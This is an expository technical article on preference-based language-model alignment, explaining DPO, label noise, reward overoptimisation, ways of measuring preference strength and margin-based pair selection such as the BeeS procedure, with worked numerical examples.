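# Selecting preference pairs by strength and regularising toward a reference model in language-model alignment

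## Preference pairs, reference models and the two failures at issue

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers, usually late in the model's development. Pretraining on large amounts of text first produces a model that continues a passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, then teaches it to respond to requests. SFT provides only answers to imitate, whereas a comparison also provides an answer to avoid. It also applies to the whole response, where SFT works word by word. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this difference as central to what preference training adds.

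Each unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response that a rater preferred, and a rejected response. For example, the prompt might ask how long to hard-boil an egg, and the rater chooses the response that gives ten minutes over the one that gives three. The rater can be a person, but Lambert reports that a strong language model now does the rating in most of the popular datasets for this kind of training.

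Researchers have tried to improve on the basic method in two ways. Some choose which pairs to train on according to how strongly one response beats the other. Others work on the constraint that keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the model that training started from. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the first kind of work as data strategy and the second as constraint mechanism.

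### From a preference to a reward

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

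The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reward gap of zero, raters are equally likely to prefer either response. With a gap of 0.5, about 62 raters in 100 prefer the better response, and with a gap of 3, about 95 do. Preference strength in this model is the size of the gap, which nobody can observe directly and researchers measure in several competing ways.

The model is a simplification. For instance, it rules out cycles in which people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences do contain such cycles. The model is still used because it turns many one-bit judgements into something a computer can fit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers train a separate reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible,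 then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### The price of moving away

Chasing a high score without limit works badly. A reward model learned from a finite set of responses is accurate only on responses somewhat like those, and a language model free to go anywhere will drift to where the scores are wrong, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. So the standard objective subtracts a charge for distance:

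$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To estimate it, one samples responses from $\pi$ and averages the log of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would almost never produce.

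The coefficient β sets how much each unit of distance costs. Its effect is easiest to see in the solution to the objective, which has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The size of the change depends on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If two responses have a reward gap of 0.5, the best model multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward response by e⁵, about 148, at β = 0.1, and by e, about 2.7, at β = 0.5.

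The formula for π\* above can be derived by writing the KL term as an average, so that the objective becomes the average of r − β log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) over responses drawn from π. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) − r/β. That expression equals log(π/π\*) − log Z(x). The average of log(π/π\*) is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, so the objective is maximised when π = π\*.

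### Cutting out the reward model

The formula is exact and, taken directly, nearly useless, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response to the prompt. The trick of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to run it backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

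The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written purely in terms of two language models, and the natural loss is the negative log of that probability, averaged over the dataset D:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\;\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

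The subscripts c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit margin, m, is how much more strongly the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. An explicit margin is the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses. Training now needs only a fixed file of pairs and two models to evaluate them, with no reward model to fit and no sampling.

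DPO also worked, at least in the first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning method that Rafailov and colleagues tested it against. In September 2026, Lambert still recommended that most practitioners start with DPO and its relatives, run on synthetic preferences.

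### What one pair does to the model

Training proceeds by small steps along the gradient of the loss. For a single pair the gradient is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

The part in brackets sets the direction of the update, making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor in front, β σ(−βm), weights the pair according to how well the model already separates the two responses. When the implicit margin is large and positive, the weight is close to zero. When the margin is negative, meaning the model has moved towards the rejected response, the weight approaches its maximum of β. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

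For the egg example, we set β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the implicit margin are zero. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the ten-minute answer and −3 for the three-minute answer. The model now gives the first answer about seven times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the second about a twentieth. The implicit margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The loss has dropped to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the weight to 0.1 × σ(−0.5) = 0.038, so the pair still affects training, but less than before.

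Preference strength does not appear in this arithmetic. An egg question with an obviously wrong answer and a pair of nearly identical poems both start at a weight of 0.05, because the dataset records only which response won. The weight depends on the state of the model, not on how much better the chosen response was, so selecting pairs by strength could use information that the weight leaves out.

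The other concerns where the process stops. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.5, so that 62 raters in 100 would choose the ten-minute answer, and suppose the data include all hundred judgements. At a margin of 5, 62 judgements each push the margin up with a weight of 0.038 and the other 38 each push it down with a weight of 0.062. These effects cancel, so the margin settles at 5, as the theory predicts. If the data include only one judgement, nothing opposes it, and the loss keeps falling as long as the margin grows. The KL constraint used in the derivation holds at the optimum but, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, not during the optimisation that leads to it.

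### Wrong labels

Label noise means pairs whose recorded preference is the reverse of the true one, so the dataset lists the worse response as chosen. A rater may choose the worse response in a hurry or sincerely believe it is better.

The DPO loss treats every recorded preference as fully reliable. If the model had reached the margin of 5 from the example above and then trained on the same pair with its label reversed, the margin would count as −5. The loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.062, so the wrong label would get about 65% more weight than the right one. A weighting that emphasises the model's mistakes also emphasises the rater's mistakes, because the loss treats both the same way. *PLC-DPO* (2026) addresses this problem by correcting labels during training, modelling each recorded preference as clean, flipped or a near tie.

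Wrong labels are common. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of noisy pairs in alignment data at 20 to 40%. They cite 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one set of chat questions, and figures no better for AI raters and reward models. Measuring noise requires a standard for which preference is correct, and open-ended answers have no obvious one. Some of the cited studies use expert judgements. In controlled experiments, researchers usually treat a large reward model's score as the truth and call it the gold reward. A preference that disagrees with the gold reward counts as noise.

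That definition covers both slips of the hand and honest disagreement. A slip can affect any pair, however large the reward gap. Honest disagreement is most common in close pairs. At a reward gap of 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 45 raters in 100 will pick the response with the lower reward. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by modelling a rater's intention first and a possible flip of the label second. Cleaning a dataset by dropping its weak pairs should remove much of the disagreement, but there is no obvious reason for it to remove the slips.

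### Too much of a good thing

The other failure is overoptimisation. Training optimises a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for true quality, and the proxy keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves it for the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases.

Suppose every label in the egg dataset is correct, and raters tend to prefer answers with a little more detail. Early in training, the model learns to add that the cook should cool the egg in cold water, and its answers improve. With further training, it keeps adding detail until it writes four paragraphs on the history of the egg timer, which no rater ever preferred. The model has extended the raters' preference for detail past the point where more detail improves an answer.

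Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. Overoptimisation does improve the model's performance on the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy isn't quite the goal.

The cleanest demonstration comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which introduced the gold-and-proxy set-up to this field. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The response with the higher gold reward was always marked as preferred, so no label was wrong. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy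 reward kept rising.

Ordinary random error in the proxy's scores does not explain the fall in gold reward either. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, raising the proxy score would still raise the gold reward on average, though by a smaller amount. The fall requires another kind of error, most plausibly systematic error on responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

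DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries at seven values of β. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries followed the same hump, rising and then falling as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs with a loose constraint did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked pairs tracked the quality of what it wrote. The decline can even leave a model worse than it was before DPO training, according to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

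### Two failures, two remedies

Label noise is an error in the data that is present before training starts, and relabelling the pairs would remove it. Overoptimisation depends on how far training goes, so the same dataset can yield a good model a quarter of the way through and a worse one at the end. The gold-reward experiment shows that correcting every label would not prevent overoptimisation. Stopping training early also leaves any wrong labels in the data.

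In practice the two failures interact, because a wrong label gives the model something false to fit and more training fits it more closely. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) discusses them under a single heading for that reason, but notes that methods for limiting how far the model moves do not fully deal with systematic noise. A falling quality curve on real data, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, can result from either failure or both.

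The two remedies enter the DPO loss at different places. Selection changes D, the set of pairs in the average, while anchoring works through β and the reference model. The loss gives some reason to doubt that selection only addresses wrong labels and anchoring only stops the model from going too far, though that division may be right. Tightening the anchor also changes which pairs the model is still learning from, because a higher β makes a pair's weight fall faster as its margin grows. A pair with a margin of 5 keeps about 76% of its starting weight at β = 0.1, but about 15% at β = 0.5. Selection can also change how far the model moves, because the remaining pairs determine how strongly and consistently the loss pulls. For each failure, we therefore need to ask whether selection helps and whether anchoring helps. If both help, they may have the same effect, in which case a developer could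 choose the cheaper one, or different effects, in which case neither can replace the other.

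## How the strength of a preference is measured

Researchers estimate the reward gap behind a preference by asking annotators how much better the chosen response is, counting how many annotators agree, timing the decision, or computing a gap from a model's scores. These methods differ greatly in price and often give conflicting estimates for the same pair.

### Graded scales

The most direct method is to ask annotators how strongly they prefer the response they chose. Annotators for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, picked a response and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, built a public dataset in which annotators marked one response as slightly better, better, or much better than the other. They did not allow ties, so that annotators would look harder at small differences.

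One person's grade is unreliable, so 3 to 5 people graded each pair, which accounts for the cost. Their agreement on the raw grades was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but much of the rise came from discarding disagreements, which raises agreement whatever the grades mean.

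The same annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and the difference between the two ratings correlated with the preference grade at 0.90. They gave the ratings and the grade in one sitting, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the two measures agree than it would be if they had been collected separately. For 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response, which shows that a direct comparison picks up differences that separate ratings miss.

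In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a stricter check on the successor dataset, HelpSteer3. They hid one annotator's judgement at a time and looked at cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. The hidden annotator also preferred that response 96.35% of the time when the remaining grades averaged 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when they averaged more. So the grades help predict which preferences another person would share. The check does not show whether the step from "slightly better" to "better" is the same size as the step from "better" to "much better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) add, in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, that two annotators who agree on the better response may still use the scale differently.

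### Agreement and response time

Agreement among annotators indicates the strength of a preference because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a larger reward gap makes a lopsided vote more likely. Four raters are unanimous about 17% of the time at a reward gap of 0.5 and about 82% of the time at a gap of 3, so a unanimous vote suggests a strong preference. However, four votes can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. A precise estimate takes many votes, and each extra vote costs money.

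Response time is easy to collect, because the annotation software can log it. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, but also when they read quickly or the responses are short. Differences in raw times between annotators therefore mostly reflect traits of the annotators, such as reading speed, rather than the strength of their preferences.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, designed a training method for signals like these, which are informative only among similar cases. The method groups comparisons that share a confounding factor, for instance all those by one annotator, and ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest. A reward model then learns to reproduce the ranking. If $s_j$ is the reward gap that the model assigns to the comparison in place j of n, the probability of the whole ranking is

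$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}$$

Each factor is the chance of drawing the right comparison next from those that remain. The 1 in the denominator comes from a dummy entry with a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of every ranking. Since every real comparison must rank above it, the model learns to give the chosen response the higher reward. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1) = \sigma(s)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Only the order of the signals matters, so an annotator's long break during one comparison has a limited effect.

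With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61 to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Ranking by annotator agreement raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better response. Ranking by the annotators' stated grade (slight or clear) raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly. They think this is probably because MultiPref's annotators also had to fill in grades, categories and justifications, so the recorded times included that work as well as the decision.

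A control with random rankings also beat the ordinary reward model on MultiPref's own test set, so some of the improvement there came from the ranking loss, not from preference strength. The random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point improvement there is more trustworthy.

### Gaps computed from models

An explicit margin requires no human annotation beyond that used to train the reward model, and scoring a pair takes one pass of that model over each response. However, the reward model's errors also affect the margin, and a large margin caused by an error is indistinguishable from one that reflects a strong preference.

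Averaging over several reward models removes some of the error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten on the same data in different random orders. For each pair they computed the mean of the ten margins and their standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i - \hat\mu)^2}$$

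where $d_i$ is the explicit margin under reward model i. The data were Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. One user asked for a singer's home address, and the pair of a refusal (chosen) and an answer (rejected) had a mean of 9.16. For another pair, both responses to a request for a running routine asked what kind the user wanted, and the mean was 0.0027. For about a quarter of the training pairs the mean was below zero, meaning that the ten models together preferred the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label.

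Among held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 with the highest mean margins, 54.4% of those with means near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Because the margin is signed, it distinguishes probable label errors from strong preferences, which an absolute margin would mix up. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing.

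Averaging ten models trained on the same data cannot remove a bias in that data, because all ten share it. If the crowdworkers liked long answers, all ten models would give long answers much higher scores. The ensemble also requires ten training runs, though only once per dataset.

The implicit margin starts at zero for every pair, so measuring it requires a model that has already been trained with DPO, at least briefly. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced the computation by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and then using it to measure the whole dataset. Khorasani and colleagues point out a weakness of this measure, which is that a response's length can affect the margin without any change in quality. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer response has more terms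 that can add up to a large log-ratio.

### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. Their annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

and the gap in the weaker pair gives a lower bound for the gap in the stronger one. The two pairs may belong to different prompts. The idea comes from decision analysis, where a method called MACBETH builds numerical scales out of such judgements, and it should suit annotators who disagree about what "significantly" means.

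Comparing two preference pairs requires annotators to read four responses for one bit of information. A dataset of n pairs contains n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons, but Chittepu and colleagues found that about two per pair were enough and that many more made results worse. Their most realistic test used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the annotator, so it doesn't show whether people would find the task as natural as the proposal assumes.

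### How far the measures agree

Deng and colleagues plotted explicit against implicit margins for the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of responses that language models have scored for quality, and found only a weak correlation. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative, and the same held in the other direction. By contrast, implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other.

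Because the correlation is strong, a small model can stand in for a larger one when computing implicit margins. The correlation is poor evidence that the implicit margin is correct, however, because two models from one family are likely to share errors, which would also make their margins correlate. Deng and colleagues conclude that explicit and implicit margins capture different patterns of preference and that a selection method should combine them, but the plots are equally compatible with one of the two margins being mostly noise.

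Chittepu and colleagues found that after ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, the implicit margins of a 3-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.29 with the gaps between the dataset's quality scores. Including those gaps in the loss during training raised the correlation to 0.34. The ordinary DPO loss contains no information about preference strength, so even 0.29 is perhaps surprisingly high.

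Even two explicit margins can conflict. Deng and colleagues took pairs that had the largest margin under one reward model among several responses to each prompt. A second reward model, about as good on the standard benchmark, often gave both responses in a pair similar scores. This would be expected from picking the maximum of a noisy score, because the selected pairs include many whose margin was overestimated. Two developers who each keep the "strongest" tenth of a dataset could therefore train on quite different pairs if they use different reward models.

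### Margins and weights in the reward model's loss

A developer who has an estimate of strength need not discard anything. The estimate can enter the loss instead, so that every pair stays in the data but strong pairs count differently. Write Δ for the explicit margin and k for the strength grade. The ordinary reward-model loss is −log σ(Δ), and the two best-known modifications are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -k\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

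Llama 2's developers introduced the margin loss and tried values of k from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". They removed the term in Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, in which k ranges from 1 to 3.

Suppose the reward model currently scores the ten-minute answer to the egg question 1.5 points above the three-minute one. The weight in the table is the size of the gradient with respect to Δ, which measures how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart.

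| Loss | Slightly better (k = 1): loss | Weight | Much better (k = 3): loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.201 | 0.182 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| Margin | 0.474 | 0.378 | 1.701 | 0.818 |
| Scaled | 0.201 | 0.182 | 0.604 | 0.547 |

Both modifications give the strong pair more weight, but the weight lasts longer under the margin loss. When the gap reaches 5, the strong pair's weight is still 0.119 under the margin loss, but only 0.020 under the scaled loss. The margin changes the gap at which the weight fades, whereas scaling multiplies the weight without changing where it fades. Scaling by 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset. Selection is the crudest form of scaling, since dropping a pair amounts to scaling it by zero.

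Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the losses on a 70-billion-parameter model using RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The scaled loss scored highest, at 92.7, while the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss again scored highest, at 93.7, compared with 93.0 for the margin loss and 92.7 for the ordinary loss.

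Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that neither formula follows from any account of how people assign grades. Someone has to decide that "much better" is worth 3, and decide again when the scale changes. Their alternative supposes that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some random error and reports the grade whose interval it falls in. The boundaries ζ between grades are parameters that the model learns along with the rewards. For a grade above zero,

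$$p(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

For example, if the gap is 1.5 and the boundaries for "better" are 1 and 2, the probability of that grade is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or about 0.24. Training raises the probability of the grades that annotators gave. The resulting models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on new data, and on benchmarks they matched or beat models trained with the hand-set losses. This method removes the arbitrary spacing, but if annotators use the scale differently, a single set of boundaries will still be wrong for some of them.

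### Offsets in DPO

DPO has no explicit margin in its loss, but the scaled implicit margin βm occupies the same position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset δ from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \delta), \qquad \delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_c) - \text{score}(y_r)\big)$$

The function f increases with the score gap, and α scales the offset. At α = 0 the loss is ordinary DPO. The justification for the offset starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each reward and choosing the response with the higher total. The probability that the noisy gap exceeds δ, rather than zero, is then σ(βm − δ).

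With the offset, strength affects a pair's weight from the first step. At β = 0.1, a pair with an offset of 1 starts with a weight of 0.073 instead of the usual 0.05. Its weight falls to 0.05 only when the implicit margin reaches 10. At that point, the model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. A large offset therefore also pushes the model away from the reference model.

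Amini and colleagues tested whether that movement is worthwhile. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and recorded the reward and KL divergence of each run. Depending on the size of the dataset, most or all of the runs that no other run beat on both higher reward and lower divergence used the offset. The test gave the offset an advantage, since the sentiment classifier that supplied the score gaps also supplied the reward. On summaries, where human ratings set the offsets, the method again beat ordinary DPO on average.

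Chittepu and colleagues use their comparisons between preferences to set an offset without any scores. In the loss for the stronger pair, the offset δ is the weaker pair's current βm. They hold this value fixed during the update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, and they cap it to keep training stable. With GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 5,000 pairs, a reward model scored this method's responses higher than ordinary DPO's on 62.2% of prompts, compared with 56.9% when the offsets came from UltraFeedback's scores.

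How comparisons were sampled mattered a lot, and ranking weak pairs correctly did not make the model write better. In the experiments with labels derived from scores, comparing every pair with two weaker ones gave 80% accuracy at ranking test pairs but a win rate of 57.8%. Comparing pairs at random, which makes strong preferences appear more often as the stronger member of a comparison, gave 71% accuracy and a win rate of 62.4%.

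Their results also reverse the order that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found. In DPO, score-based offsets won 61.3% of comparisons with the ordinary method, and score-based scaling won 53.7%. The two studies used different models, data and sizes of score gap. They also used different tests, since RewardBench measures how well a model ranks responses, while a win rate compares the responses that models write. The loss that works better for a reward model may therefore not work better for DPO.

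### Allowing for uncertain prompts

A fixed offset treats a grade of "better" alike on a clear question and on a vague one where annotators were half guessing. The method that Khorasani and colleagues published in September 2026 adds a learned scale q(x) for each prompt, between ½ and 2. The expression inside σ takes one of two forms, with τ setting the size of the margin:

$$\frac{\beta m}{q(x)} - \tau k \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\beta m - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

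Suppose βm is 1.5, τk is 1 and q is 2. The left-hand form divides only the implicit margin by q and gives −0.25. This raises the threshold for βm on uncertain prompts, in this case from 1 to 2. The right-hand form divides the whole difference by q and gives 0.25. The threshold stays at 1, but the loss becomes less sensitive on either side of it.

Most prompts in the data have only one pair, which is far too little to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They compute each pair's implicit margin with the pilot that did not train on its prompt. They then train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, and keep its output fixed while the final model trains. In the strongest version, they also divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens,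 which deals with the length problem.

On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary DPO 65.3% of the time. Fixing q at 1 while keeping the length correction cut that to 56.6%. Without the length correction, the right-hand form reached 55.8%, little more than the 54.8% for fixed margins alone. Amini and colleagues' offset reached 52.8%, with a confidence interval that included 50%. All these results come from a single random seed, and because of the five pilot models, the comparison with DPO does not match total computation. It is also unclear what q measures. Khorasani and colleagues caution that it may reflect annotators' uncertainty or anything else that made the pilot models' margins miss their targets.

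## The case for training on strongly separated pairs

Once every pair in a dataset has an estimated margin, a developer can train on the pairs with the widest margins and discard the rest. Deng and colleagues give the fullest defence of this policy. They argue that label errors make a model learn weaker preferences than the true ones, and that training on wide margins counteracts this. They also report that models trained on a tenth of a dataset or less often beat models trained on all of it.

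### How noise shrinks the learned reward

The argument assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, r(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), ω\*⟩. The features φ(x, y) are a list of numbers describing the response, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and ω\* is the list of true weights. Let g > 0 be the reward gap between the better response and the worse one. The rater perceives g + ζ, where ζ is a random error, and prefers the better response with probability σ(g + ζ).

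The curve σ flattens as its argument grows. An error that widens the perceived gap therefore adds less to the probability than an equal error in the other direction takes away, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[\sigma(g+\zeta)\big] < \sigma(g)$$

Suppose the gap g is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5. Without the error, raters would pick the better response σ(2) = 88.1% of the time. With it, they do so 97.1% of the time when the error is +1.5 and 62.2% when it is −1.5, an average of 79.7%. An error-free gap of 1.37 would produce the same average, so a reward model fitted to these labels learns about two thirds of the true gap. In the limit where the error is far larger than the gap, the labels favour either response with equal probability and the best weights are zero.

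This half of the argument mostly holds up. The inequality holds for errors of any size that are symmetric around zero, so Deng and colleagues don't need to assume that the error is small compared with the gap. The symmetry assumption matters more, because the model learns any bias the raters share.

It is less clear how much harm the shrinkage does. Multiplying every reward by two thirds leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. In DPO the best model depends on the reward divided by β, so this has the same effect as raising β by half, and a developer could undo it by lowering β. The shrinkage is harder to correct when label noise is uneven. If medical questions have noisier labels than cooking questions, the model will learn too little from the medical ones, and no single value of β will correct both.

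### How selection inflates it again

When the perceived gap g + ζ is wide, σ is nearly flat, so the error ζ seldom changes which response wins. Because these pairs are selected on a noisy score, their error also tends to be positive, which makes their preferences look clearer than they are. Both effects raise the learned weights.

In the example above, half the pairs have a perceived gap of 3.5 and half a perceived gap of 0.5. If a developer keeps only the first half, the raters choose the better response 97.1% of the time and the fitted gap is 3.5. The true gap is 2, and training on all the pairs gave 1.37. Deng and colleagues hope for a balance between shrinkage and inflation, but they give no reason to expect the two to cancel. The result depends on the cutoff and on the amount of noise, which the developer doesn't know.

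The overshoot arises because selection used the same noisy gap that produced the labels. In practice the margin usually comes from a separate model, whose errors may have little to do with the raters'. Suppose such a model selects pairs whose true gap is 5, and the raters make the same errors as before. The fitted gap is then 4.16, or 83% of the true gap, compared with 68% for pairs with a true gap of 2. Strongly separated pairs therefore lose a smaller share of their gap to noise, which is a more modest claim than that selection inflates the gap, and probably a safer one.

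Deng and colleagues qualify their own argument by warning that regularisation or early stopping is "indispensable" when the selected pairs are separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Scaling up those weights then lowers the loss without end. Selection makes separability more likely because it removes the conflicting judgements that would otherwise stop the margins from growing.

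In an experiment described in their appendix, they trained two instruct models (models already tuned to follow requests) for two epochs, or passes through the data, on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the widest explicit or implicit margins, at β = 0.01. The models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented this. So the case for wide margins depends on some limit on how far training goes.

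### The BeeS procedure

Explicit and implicit margins often conflict, so Deng and colleagues combine them in a procedure called BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection).

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data.
2. Compute two margins for every pair in the dataset, an explicit one from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model and an implicit one from the small model.
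3. Convert each margin m to a number between 0 and 1. Values below a floor L count as L, values above a ceiling U count as U, and p = (m − L)/(U − L). The floor is −2, and the ceiling lies near the top of the observed margins, so that a few outliers do not stretch the scale.
4. Combine the numbers from the K sources (here two):

$$P = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i + \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)}$$

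5. Train on the pairs with the highest P, leaving out any with negative margins.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the sources err independently and both responses are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. Suppose the two sources give a pair 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.27 and 0.07, so P = 0.27/0.34 = 0.79. If both sources give another pair 0.7, P = 0.49/0.58 = 0.84, so that pair ranks higher even though neither of its values reaches 0.9.

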